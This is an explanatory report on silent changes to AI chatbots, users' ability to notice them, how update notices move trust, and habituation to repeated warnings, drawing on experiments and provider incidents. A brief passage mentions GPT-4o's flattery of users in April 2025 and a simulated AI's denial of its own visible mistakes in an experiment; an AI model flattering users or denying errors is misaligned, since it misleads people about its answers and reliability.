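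Vasilyev's own study used ordinary chat interfaces, where users can't hold the model to one version. For 30 days from 13 September 2026, five configurations of Claude, Gemini and Mistral scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents, from −5 to +5, and of 15 hypothetical reforms, from 1 to 5. Each configuration ran twice a day, always in a new chat. Two same-day runs of a Claude or Gemini model differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points per presidential action. Runs on consecutive days differed by slightly more, most likely because Vasilyev shuffled the list of items every day, and the gap grew slowly as the runs got further apart. Three changes stood out from this variation.

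Mistral's answers changed in a single step on 27 September. Its comments on the presidential actions became almost three times as long, and its average confidence in those scores fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. Its confidence was lower on each of the 16 days after the step than on any of the 14 days before. In the interface, the incognito mode had a new name, and a day later the separate "Think" option disappeared. Mistral had described the move to a new system in its release notes. But the company moved accounts in phases from 14 September, so users could not learn from the notes which day their own chatbot had changed.

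Claude Sonnet 5 behaved differently on six days between 18 and 24 September. On those days, when Vasilyev asked for its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, it answered August 2026 instead of January. Its comments were also about 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as less contested. Both the stated cutoff and the answers returned to normal for one day, on 22 September. A model's statements about itself are weak evidence, but here they changed on the same days as its answers.

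In the third change, Claude Opus 5 answered more neutrally on five days between 15 and 21 September. At its "High" setting, it gave 8.0% of the presidential actions a score of zero, compared with 0.3% on the other days before 22 September. The published system prompt had not changed, and Vasilyev does not know the cause.

A user would have had little chance of noticing this. Someone who asked Opus about one presidential action on one of those days would have had about a 92% chance of getting a nonzero score, which is what Opus nearly always gave on ordinary days. Vasilyev collected 80 scores a day from each setting, so about six zeros stood out against the usual none or one.

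Vasilyev found the five unusual Opus days by looking at the data, which makes it easier to mistake chance for a pattern. Vasilyev therefore also compared all the days before Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September with all the days from then on, and 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly. The study can't show whether any of the three changes made the chatbots less reliable, because there is no agreed correct score for a president's decision. Fixed prompts also detect only changes that affect the answers to those prompts, which is one reason providers with large test sets still miss faults.

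### When users say a model got worse

Twice in recent years, Anthropic confirmed a fault after users had complained about it. In August 2025, users began reporting worse answers from Claude. At first the reports looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic eventually traced them to three faults in the systems that run its models. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and the third made the system pick lower-quality responses too often. In the worst hour, the routing fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

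The degradation began on 5 August, according to an Anthropic status notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company announced on 12 September that it had identified all the root causes. By then, the users who complained had been right for more than a month. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

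The second case was Claude Code in spring 2026. The 100-word limit that Anthropic removed after four days was the last of three changes behind the complaints. On 4 March, Anthropic had lowered the tool's default "effort" setting from high to medium, because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. On 26 March, it introduced a bug while trying to speed up sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Claude Code was supposed to discard its old reasoning once when such a session resumed, but the bug made it do so on every turn. As a result, it lost the reasons for its earlier choices and repeated itself.

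Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic's staff could not reproduce the problems in their own use or in tests. A separate change to how the program displayed its thinking had hidden the bug in most of the sessions they tried. The company said that specific, reproducible examples from users made it possible to find and fix the faults.

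Anthropic had explained the lower effort setting in a dialog inside Claude Code, but Fortune (2026) reported in mid-April that many users complained the company had not highlighted the change. Some people suspected Anthropic of weakening its model on purpose, which the company denied. Ten days later, Fortune (2026) described users who felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints. Users who have correctly noticed a decline can take a provider's failure to find a fault as a denial.

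A clear case of users complaining when nothing had changed is harder to find. The closest is OpenAI's October 2025 investigation of Codex, its programming tool. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. Tests of past versions of the program and of two months of prompt changes showed no loss of quality. The team did find smaller problems, including slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer in less than 0.25% of sessions.

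Changes in how people used Codex probably explain some of the rest. When a conversation gets too long, Codex summarises it and starts again from the summary. A growing share of sessions reached that point, and the team's tests confirmed that performance fell with each additional summary. Users had also connected more outside tools. A programmer whose project had grown since the summer could therefore have got worse results from the same model and blamed an update.

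Complaints are good evidence of a change only if people complain less when nothing has changed. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, reports an Android Authority poll in which over 60% of more than 1,200 respondents said Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months. The respondents chose to take part, and nobody knows what the same poll would have shown after months without any updates. In Mohanty and colleagues' study, participants reported a change in most of the cases where the researchers knew nothing had changed. A programmer's example that used to work and now repeatedly fails is much stronger evidence than a poll response, because the provider can run it again.

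### From face matching to chatbots

Some changes to a chatbot, such as new swearing or flattery, are far easier to notice than a new face-recognition model because users can spot them without running a test. In August 2026, a journalist was discussing a television series with ChatGPT when it started swearing without being asked to. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* reports that colleagues had noticed the same thing and that a quick search turned up two online discussions of it. In April 2025, users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days.

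People who notice a change still have to guess at its cause. The journalist linked the swearing to that week's revision of OpenAI's published rules for its models, which let the context of a conversation override the default against profanity. According to Viltovsky's Russian summary, *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом*, one user thought the chatbot was copying people's style, but another rejected this because they never swore. These are folk theories much like those in the photograph diaries.

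A change in reliability is probably harder to notice in a chatbot than in the face-matching study. Mohanty's participants could see the number of results, and even a drop from 378 faces to 20 didn't help them notice. A chatbot usually gives one fluent answer, and a wrong answer can look just like a right one. Programmers are more likely than most users to notice because their code often fails soon after the model makes a mistake. Long experience with one version may help, but the face-matching study can't show how much because its participants did only eight tasks.

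Changes in a model's manner can also mislead people about its reliability. In Wang and Yin's experiments, participants got no feedback on which recommendations were right, and those who thought the explanations had changed more also tended to think the updated model had become more accurate. If chatbot users reason the same way, a new tone could lead them to trust the model more on tasks where it has not improved. Although users can notice a new tone on their own, they may well need to be told whether the answers are any more reliable.

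## How trust moves when people hear that a model was updated

After hearing about an update, a person may have a better estimate of the model's reliability, the same estimate or a worse one. Suppose the updated model gets a share r of some task right. A user expects it to get b₀ right before she reads a notice and b₁ afterwards. The notice has helped her if

|b₁ − r| < |b₀ − r|

and has harmed her if the gap on the left is the larger one.

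The small firm's model fell from 95% to 80% accuracy on questions about employment law. If a notice lowers the owner's expectation from 95% to 85%, the gap between expectation and accuracy shrinks from 15 points to 5. If the owner still expects 95%, the gap stays at 15. If the owner assumes "updated" means better and expects 98%, the gap grows to 18. If the owner is alarmed and expects 50%, the gap grows to 30, even though trust moved in the right direction.

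Most experiments ask people to rate their trust on a scale instead of measuring their expectations this way. The ratings can show that trust rose, but not whether it rose too far, because no point on a seven-point scale corresponds to a model that is right 80% of the time.

### An update message after a run of mistakes

*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) came close to testing a real update notice. In the study, 300 people classified pictures with a simulated AI, half of them working with shapes and half with animals. Some pictures were familiar, such as a circle or a cat, and others showed invented shapes or obscure animals such as the markhor. Participants could see whether the AI was right about the familiar pictures, but they had to decide whether to believe it about the unfamiliar ones, and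 the researchers never told them the correct answers.

Participants went through three phases of ten pictures each. The AI was right 80% of the time in the first phase, 20% in the second and 80% in the third. Before the third phase, four groups each saw a different message: an apology, a denial of any mistakes, a promise to do better, or news of an update. A fifth group saw no message. All four messages began by acknowledging the person's mistrust and ended with the hope that the person could trust the AI again. The update message added that the AI's performance depended on its machine learning model and that "this model has just been updated", but it gave no figures and didn't describe the change.

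On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust fell during the bad phase from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. At the end of the third phase, after adjustment for earlier ratings, people who had read the update message rated their trust about 0.7 points higher than people who had seen no message, which roughly equals the drop during the bad phase. Their trust was also about 0.7 points higher than the promise group's and a full point higher than the denial group's. The apology group had the second-highest trust, but it was clearly higher only than the denial group's.

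Trust in the update group ended higher than it had been in the first phase, although the AI was no more accurate than it had been then. Pareek and colleagues show this in a chart but report no statistical test of it, so the evidence for this result is weaker than the evidence for how the messages ranked.

Participants' comments suggest why the update message worked better than the promise. Several found a machine's promise insincere, or assumed that the AI had already been doing its best. A technical change seemed more likely to have an effect, and it offered an innocent explanation for the errors. One person no longer suspected the AI of giving wrong answers on purpose. The denial led people to conclude that the AI was deceiving them, because they had seen its mistakes.

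### Repaired trust and calibrated trust

People had lost trust in an AI that was usually wrong. When it became usually right, those who had read about an update regained more trust than the others. But because accuracy rose for every group, any message that increased trust, even a false one, would have looked helpful.

The AI was 80% accurate in both the first and third phases, but the update group trusted it more at the end than at the start. At most one of those levels of trust can have been calibrated to the AI's accuracy, and the ratings can't show which. Pareek and colleagues compared the messages only by these ratings, not by how often people accepted right and wrong answers after reading each message. Only the update group had a six-second pause while the model supposedly updated, which may have made the change more convincing.

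A design that included a failed update could separate calibration from persuasion:

| After the bad phase | No message | Update message |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises to 80% | Tested | Tested: trust about 0.7 points higher |
| Accuracy stays at 20% | Not tested | Not tested |

G is the message's effect on trust in the first row, where the update works, and B is its effect in the second, where the update fails. Pareek and colleagues measured G. If B were also about 0.7, the message would raise trust whether or not the model had improved, and people would probably accept more wrong answers after a failed update. If B were close to zero, people would be treating the message as a reason to look at the model again and basing their trust on its answers. The difference G − B measures how much the message helps people tell a good update from a bad one. Some participants said they had regained trust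 only because the AI also did better, which is weak evidence that B is smaller than G.

Another useful version of the experiment would start with a good AI, announce an update and then make the AI worse. This happened to ChatGPT users in April 2025, when OpenAI announced an improved GPT-4o.

People who try out a new version may also draw too broad a conclusion. In Pareek and colleagues' study, the odds that participants would agree with the AI about an unfamiliar picture were about 1.6 times as high if it had just got a familiar one right. Generalizing this way is sensible if the AI is about as reliable on both, but an update can change its reliability on one and not the other. Llama 3.1 improved in law and got worse in physics, so a lawyer who tested it on law and then asked it about physics would have trusted it too much.

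### Stated accuracy and experienced accuracy

A notice can also give an accuracy figure, which users weigh against their own experience. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters would want to meet again, with advice from a model. Some people read that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases, and others read no figure. Everyone then got the same advice on the same forty dates. After the first twenty, a screen showed each person their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

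Yin and colleagues recorded whether participants switched to the model's answer when their first guess differed from it. The stated figure explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched before the feedback screen and 1.4% afterwards.

In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model scored either 55% or 100% on the first twenty dates. After a perfect score, people who had read "90%" still followed the model more than people who had read "60%". After a score of 55%, the researchers detected no difference. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, used stated figures of 50% and 90%. With that wider gap, the stated figure mattered even after a score of 55%.

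If chatbot users behave similarly, a figure in a notice will influence them most in the first days after an update, before they have much experience of the new version. During those days they also most need the figure to be correct and are least able to tell if it is misleading.

A user's own experience isn't always better evidence. A model that is right 80% of the time will usually get between 13 and 19 of a user's first 20 questions right, so its accuracy could appear to be anywhere from 65% to 95%. Yin and colleagues warn that a few early errors could make people distrust an accurate model. The provider may have tested the model on thousands of questions, but perhaps not on the kind this user asks. Yin and colleagues' participants also saw the model's score on a screen, an advantage that chatbot users lack.

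People agreed with the model more often in the second half, even though they had read that it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. The explanation that best fits the data is that they compared the model with themselves, since only 3.4% of participants had matched its accuracy in the first half. Users who are honestly told that a model has got worse may therefore keep relying on it because they expect, perhaps correctly, to do even worse without it.

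Researchers have studied the same question in older kinds of automation. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers introduced an automated aid to people as 90%, 75% or 60% reliable, when its true reliability was 75%. In such studies, people generally adjust their judgement of an aid as they use it, but not immediately. Experiments that told operators how likely an aid was to be right have had mixed results overall.

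Part of the reason may be that people can understand an accuracy figure without knowing when to act on it. A user who hears that a model is right 80% of the time still doesn't know which 20% of its answers to reject. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies could make a stated accuracy easier to understand, but better understanding did not necessarily improve reliance.

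Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* that a model's stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence than its confidence on whether people followed it.

### First impressions and slow recovery

The order in which people see good and bad answers also matters. In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) had 201 people search for housing on a simulated website in three sessions over a week, with two searches per session. Only one of the twelve homes met all the requirements, and participants could ask an AI system for a suggestion. Within a session, the system's suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the eight sequences of correct and incorrect sessions and did not tell them when the system's accuracy changed.

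Among people who got only one good session, average trust over the week was higher when that session came first than when it came last. Among those who got two good sessions, the order made no detectable difference. When a bad first session was followed by two good ones, trust developed later, but it still rose after each good session.

People's behaviour changed faster than this. The table shows what share of the people who viewed the system's suggestion then submitted it as their answer, for the first and second search in each session. Each group had only about 25 people, so the individual figures are rough.

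| Suggestions in the three sessions | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | 35%, 63% | 61%, 65% | 84%, 89% |
| Right, right, wrong | 41%, 67% | 42%, 71% | 11%, 11% |
| Wrong, wrong, right | 12%, 0% | 0%, 7% | 67%, 73% |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 0%, 20% | 8%, 20% | 13%, 14% |

Most people stopped submitting the suggestions as soon as they became wrong, and started again as soon as they became right. They didn't need a notice because they could open the suggested listing and compare it with the requirements. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a paper on how people's beliefs about an AI change with use, distinguishes deciding whether to accept a particular recommendation from forming expectations about the system that guide later reliance. In Tolmeijer and colleagues' study, checking the listings let people make sound decisions about individual suggestions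 even when their expectations of the system were out of date.

But checking helps only people who still ask for suggestions. In the group that got only wrong suggestions, the share who asked fell from 54% in the first search to 29% in the last. If the system had improved in a fourth session, most of them would probably have missed the improvement, like the nurse who gave up on Fable 5.

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) found that a few confident but wrong answers did lasting damage to trust, even when people learned after every question whether the AI had been right. Participants saw a simulated AI system answer 60 invented questions and show its confidence in each answer. Each time, they judged whether the system was right and bet up to 10 cents on that judgement. For one group, the confidence levels were a fair guide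 to the system's accuracy throughout. The other group saw ten such questions, then five answers that were confident but wrong, then 45 more normal questions. This second group bet 5 cents on average and judged the system correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the first group.

The researchers then varied the number of confident errors. One error did not have a statistically clear effect on bets, but three did. Among people who saw nine, correct judgements rose from 72% to 84% after the fortieth question, while the average bet rose only from 5.6 to 5.8 cents. People who saw no confident errors bet 6.8 cents at that stage. Those who saw nine had largely relearned when to believe the system but were still reluctant to bet on it.

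Nobody told these people that the errors had stopped. A provider that has fixed a fault can tell its users so, and Pareek and colleagues' results suggest that this would help trust recover. The case for a notice is therefore strongest when a provider has fixed a fault that users noticed, as Anthropic had in September 2025.

An update notice reaches both people who trust the model too little and people who trust it too much. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports an experiment in which an assistant built on a language model adapted its behaviour to each user's current level of trust. Users made more accurate decisions, with less under-reliance when their trust was low and less over-reliance when it was high. The assistant had access to each user's trust level, which a real one would have to infer, and simple rules for inferring it had trouble identifying moments of low and high trust. A release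 note can't adapt to each reader, so wording that brings back a discouraged user could also lead an overconfident one to check the model's output even less.

### When "updated" means "better"

Participants in Pareek and colleagues' experiment inferred an improvement that the update message did not mention. One "assumed the updated model would produce more accurate judgements". *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), a study of AI systems that learn from users' feedback, links such assumptions to automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much. It treats demonstrations of what a system does as a better basis for trust.

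*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of real people) with advice from an AI. How willing they were to agree with the advice depended on how capable they expected the AI to be.

It is harder to say how much trust the word "updated" adds by itself. Wang and Yin told all their participants about the update, so they had no comparison group that used the new version without being told. In the study by Mohanty and colleagues, participants rated a better model as more accurate without any announcement, so a rise in trust after an announced update may come only from better answers.

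People can also have a good reason to expect more from a new version. *The Evaluative Advantage of Novel Alternatives* explains that people avoid options that have served them badly, so they never collect the evidence that would correct an unlucky first impression. The resulting bias takes time to build up, so it affects old products more than new ones. A user who gave up on a chatbot after two unlucky answers may have underestimated it. News of an update gives her a reason to try again, and some optimism brings her estimate closer to the truth.

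The assumption that an update improved the model is safest after a failure that the user has seen. The AI in the second phase of Pareek and colleagues' study got 80% of its answers wrong, so almost any change would have helped. If a model already gets 95% of a user's questions right, an update can raise its accuracy by at most 5 percentage points but could lower it by much more.

The provider's reason for the update also matters, since some changes, like the lower effort setting in Claude Code, aren't meant to improve answers. Even when a provider aims for better answers, performance on some tasks can get worse, as it did on olympiad maths between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

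All this makes it harder to announce a decline. Someone who reads only the word "updated" may trust the model more on the task the notice warns about. Someone who reads the whole notice may let the good news offset the bad. Suppose the owner of the small firm, who expected 95% accuracy, adds 2 points because the model is new and then subtracts 7 because of a vague warning about legal questions. The owner now expects 90% accuracy, but the model is right 80% of the time. The notice has helped, but the firm will still accept too many wrong answers.

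Yin and colleagues' first experiment suggests that bad news may also have less effect than good news. Before the feedback screen, people who had read that the model was 60% or 70% accurate followed it about as often as people who had read no figure. Only figures of 90% and 95% made a clear difference. Perhaps the low figures had little effect because participants already expected a machine to be mediocre at predicting romance. People who act on a chatbot's answers without checking them presumably expect more of it, so a low figure might affect them more.

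None of these experiments told people that an updated model had become worse, so they can't show how strongly people would respond. People might also overreact. Participants in Dhuliawala and colleagues' study were still betting less long after the system had returned to normal, and users who stop relying on a model because of a warning may be just as slow to start again.

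## Why repeated notices stop being seen

A notice can correct a person's trust only if she takes it in. Pareek and colleagues showed each participant one update message in a short session, but a regular chatbot user would get such messages for years, among everything else that appears on her screen. Most of the evidence on how repetition affects attention comes from computer security research on why people click past warnings about dangerous websites and apps.

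### Habituation and other reasons to miss a notice

Habituation means responding less to something because it keeps recurring. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains it with a theory from 1970. When someone first sees a warning, the brain forms a model of it. The next time, it automatically compares the warning with that model. If the two match, the person relies on the model and pays less attention to the warning. If the warning looks different, attention returns.

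In *Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2014) scanned people's brains as they habituated to repeated security warnings, and concluded that habituation comes from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness. People also habituated to pictures of ordinary software, though less strongly.

A person may instead dismiss a notice because she is tired, in which case she will respond weakly to new messages as well as old ones. Or she may read it and decide to ignore it. CybSafe's *Don't work. Can't work?* describes an experiment in which all 120 participants noticed a warning about a PDF file, and 81.7% downloaded the file anyway. Vance and colleagues report that more than half of those who ignored the warning later said they did so because they saw warnings every day. And someone who has never opened a provider's release notes can't have habituated to them.

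These causes need different remedies. A new design may regain the attention of someone who has habituated to the old one, but it won't help someone who read the notice and correctly judged it irrelevant, or someone who never visits the page.

### Measuring attention over days and weeks

Researchers can't tell from a click alone which of these causes was at work, so they also measure attention. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity, and a weaker response to a repeated picture than to a new one is a sign of habituation. Eye trackers count fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, because people look at fewer spots in a familiar picture. Researchers can also record mouse movements, since people tend to move the cursor faster over a message they aren't attending to.

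The brain's response to a repeated warning falls quickly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015), an fMRI study, reports a dramatic drop in activity in the visual centres after only the second exposure to a warning, according to its abstract as quoted in Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015). The study also tested a polymorphic warning, which looks different each time it appears. People habituated to it less than to a conventional warning, both in the scanner and in a mouse-tracking experiment. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) reported the same pattern, with 25 people in the scanner and 80 at their own computers.

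Outside the laboratory, people get breaks between warnings, and habituation partly wears off during a break. Vance and colleagues therefore scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their gaze. Each day, participants saw 260 pictures for three seconds each, including 20 warnings that always looked the same and 20 that changed, each shown four times. The researchers also mixed in software screens that participants had never seen, to separate habituation from fatigue.

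Participants made 9.1 fixations per viewing on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, fixations fell by about a quarter of a fixation each time a warning was repeated, or about 0.76 between the first viewing and the fourth. By the next day, participants had regained 0.37. A day's break therefore restored about half of the lost attention, and the remaining loss built up over the week. In the brain scans, recovery was clear on days two to four but not on day five. Attention to polymorphic warnings fell more slowly but recovered no better overnight.

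People who pay less attention to a warning may still obey it, because they can recognise it at a glance. To see whether they do, Vance and colleagues ran a three-week experiment with 102 students, who used their own Android phones. Every weekday, the students installed and ranked three apps from a store that they believed had no connection to the researchers. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions that should make them refuse an app, such as deleting their photos or recording from the microphone at any time. A little over a third of the warnings included one of these.

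| Warning design | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Same look every time (55 students) | 87% | 55% |
| Changing look (47 students) | 87% | 76% |

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, and the effect of each one was tiny. In the researchers' statistical model, every additional warning with a fixed look multiplied the odds of refusing a risky app by e^(−0.027), or about 0.97. But the average student saw about 71 warnings, and over that many the effect compounds:

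fixed look: e^(−0.027 × 71) ≈ 0.15

changing look: e^(−0.012 × 71) ≈ 0.43

The odds of refusal therefore fell by about 85% when the warnings' look stayed fixed and 57% when it changed. The 71 warnings include harmless ones that required no caution, so these contributed to the decline. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of refusal, although that estimate is imprecise.

Nothing bad happened to students who installed risky apps, so some may have concluded that the warnings were empty. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that this "crying wolf" effect could explain part of the decline. It can't easily explain the 21-point gap between the two groups at the end, because both had the same experience of false alarms. Either habituation or the "crying wolf" effect could have caused the 11-point fall among students who saw changing warnings.

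If a provider varied the look of its update notices in the same way, people would probably look at all of them for longer, even the trivial ones.

### How habituation spreads

People can habituate to a message they have never seen if it resembles one they see often. Psychologists call this generalisation. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested it on 600 people who had signed up to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a small box showed their score, and they had to click "continue". Some participants got a security warning after the first picture, before any score box. Others got it after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 boxes.

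The researchers used four imitation Firefox messages. A request for the user's location looked most like the score box, followed by a request to install a browser add-on. The other two looked quite different. One asked whether to save a program, and the other whether to open a spreadsheet containing macros, small programs that can carry malicious code. The percentages below are converted from the odds in the researchers' model.

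| Message | Resemblance to the score box | Accepted when seen first | Accepted after 14 score boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share location | Strong | 25% | 46% |
| Install add-on | Moderate | 25% | 39% |
| Save program | Weak | 3% | 3% |
| Open spreadsheet with macros | Weak | 13% | 8% |

The increase was clear for the location request but barely statistically significant for the add-on. The researchers detected no change for the two messages that looked different. To check for fatigue, they showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. People responded to the duck no faster after 14 score boxes than at the start, so fatigue probably doesn't explain the other results.

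Most people see fewer than fourteen boxes in about five minutes. A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports three more experiments, two of them in the field. It argues that habituation can spread even when people can consciously tell a warning from a routine notification. Making warnings look different, or requiring a different response to them, reduced the spread.

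A provider that puts all its update notices in the same box may teach users to dismiss the important ones. Suppose a chatbot announces a new voice and then a friendlier tone, each time with a "Got it" button. A month later, it uses the same box to announce that the model has become less reliable on employment law. A small-business owner who has learned to dismiss that box may well do so again. If the provider instead makes the notice about the new voice look like a security alert, it also weakens people's response to real security alerts.

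Changing the wording of a familiar dialog may not help much. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same dialog repeatedly in quick succession. When its text changed, only 14% noticed immediately.

### Warnings that people heed

People don't tune out every warning. Between late April and early July 2013, Chrome and Firefox recorded how users responded to more than 25 million security warnings during ordinary browsing. The table shows how often users continued to the site anyway.

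| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing, where a fake site tries to steal passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Problem with the site's security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six warnings, most people turned back. Laboratory studies had suggested that people ignore warnings much more often, partly because participants felt safe in the lab or wanted to finish their task.

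Chrome's certificate warning, by far the most common of its three warnings, was the exception. Certificates from issuers the browser didn't trust caused 56% of these warnings. Users continued past 81.8% of those, with about half of the clicks coming within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates caused 18% of the warnings. Users continued past 57.4% of those, with half of the clicks coming within 2.7 seconds. This fits habituation but doesn't prove it, because the problems differed in more than frequency. An expired certificate often appears on a site that used to work normally, so the warning comes as a surprise.

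Design, as well as repetition, affects whether people heed a warning. Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning so that its appearance steered people towards the safe choice, and the share who chose not to continue to the site rose from 37% to 62%.

Reeder, Felt and colleagues surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users who had just seen a real warning (*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, 2018). Users' reasons for obeying or ignoring it were varied and depended on the context, and no single failure, such as habituation, stood out. A survey may miss some habituation, though, because people can't easily report a process they aren't aware of.

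Browser makers also limit how often people see warnings. Weinberger and Felt point out in *A Week to Remember* that users trust a browser less when it repeats a warning they consider a false alarm. Following the same reasoning, Chrome's newer warning about unencrypted websites does not keep appearing for sites a person visits regularly, as Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) explain in *HTTPS by default*. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one of these warnings a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three.

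Hospital prescribing software, which alerts doctors to problems such as allergies and dangerous drug combinations, has had less success. A 2006 review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many overrides are sensible, such as when an alert warns against combining two drugs that the patient has taken together for years. But a doctor who has dismissed dozens of irrelevant alerts may dismiss an important one by reflex, and the override rate includes both kinds of dismissal.

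### Standing disclaimers

Many chatbots permanently display a line such as "can make mistakes" near the text box. It looks the same every day and requires no response, so regular users probably stop noticing it quickly.

A disclaimer can change how much people rely on a model's advice without helping them judge when to rely on it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson tested a disclaimer and two other interventions on 400 people, who received a language model's advice on logic questions and on estimating quantities in pictures. The interventions reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which means accepting good advice as well as rejecting bad advice. The experiment was too short to show whether a disclaimer still has any effect after months of use.

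Even someone who reads the disclaimer every day learns nothing from it about an update. It was true that the small firm's model could make mistakes when it answered 95% of employment-law questions correctly, and still true when that figure fell to 80%. The disclaimer could have prompted the owner to check some answers, but not to check more of them after the update.

### How many notices a year?

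OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and Google has recently moved much faster. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, noted in November 2026 that Google's release of 18 November was its fourth model in seven weeks. At that pace, users would get roughly 30 notices a year (4 ÷ 7 × 52) if a provider announced every release.

Providers also change system prompts, filters and routing between releases. Nobody outside the companies knows how often, so the last row of the table assumes one such change a week.

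| What providers announce | Notices a year from one assistant | Notices a year from three assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Major updates, at GPT-4o's pace | 5 | 15 |
| Every release, at Google's pace in autumn 2026 | 30 | 90 |
| Every release at that pace, plus one other change a week | 82 | 246 |

Google may not keep up this pace, and not every release changes the model a particular person uses. The middle row is therefore probably too high for most people today.

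Ninety notices a year is fewer than two a week. The students in the app-store experiment saw almost as many warnings in three weeks, so a chatbot user would have much more time to recover between notices. That many notices might not cause much habituation on their own.

But users would receive update notices alongside many other notifications. An analysis of about 40,000 Android users, cited in the 2019 *Fog of Warnings* study, found that they received an average of 26 notifications a day, or about 9,500 a year. Ninety update notices would add about 1% to that. If the notices look like other notifications, people may already be habituated to them when the first one arrives.

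The user may also reasonably decide to stop reading the notices if only 4 of the 90 concern something she relies on. Because this is a decision and not habituation, changing how the notices look wouldn't get her to read them again.

### Where the comparison with security warnings fails

A browser security warning appears when the user is about to do something risky. It stops the page from loading and makes the user choose between going back and continuing. An update notice usually appears when the user is doing something with little risk, such as opening the app to ask for a recipe. The user may not need the information until three weeks later, when deciding whether to check a contract summary.

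The success of browser warnings is a poor guide to how well update notices will work. Firefox's malware warning stopped more than nine in ten visits because it appeared at the moment of danger and blocked the page. Someone who reads an update notice has to remember it later and recognise when it applies, as a patient does after reading a changed drug label. They could read the notice carefully and still forget it by the time they need it. Experiments on habituation don't measure this kind of forgetting.

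The right response to an update notice is also harder to work out. The students in the app-store experiment knew exactly which permissions to refuse, and refusing took one click. Caution is usually the right response to a security warning, but an update notice may call for more trust on one subject and less on another.

Some of these differences depend on the design of the notice. If a chatbot said it had become less reliable on employment law just as the owner of the firm asked an employment question, the notice would work much more like a security warning. The owner could also become habituated to it in the same way if it appeared with every such question.

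## Whether people read and understand release notes

Providers describe many updates only in release notes, on a page that users have to find. Few people visit such a page so often that they stop paying attention to it. The greater risk is that they never see it, or that they read it and learn nothing useful.

For a release note to help someone, the provider has to publish a note that covers the change. The affected user has to open it, understand what it means for her own tasks, and change what she does. The losses at each step multiply. Suppose a provider's notes cover half of the changes that matter, a third of the affected users open them, half of those readers understand the relevant line, and half of those who understand it act on it:

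1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/24

The notes would then help about 4% of the people who needed them. These figures are invented, but they show why the number of published notes is a poor measure of their effect.

### What software release notes contain

Developers of ordinary software keep records of their changes, so there is good evidence of what their release notes leave out. *An Empirical Study of Software Release Notes*, by Abebe, Ali and Hassan, compared eight release notes for three programs with the developers' records of fixed bugs, improvements and new features. Each note listed between 6% and 26% of the recorded changes, and together they listed 201 of 1,105, or about 18%.

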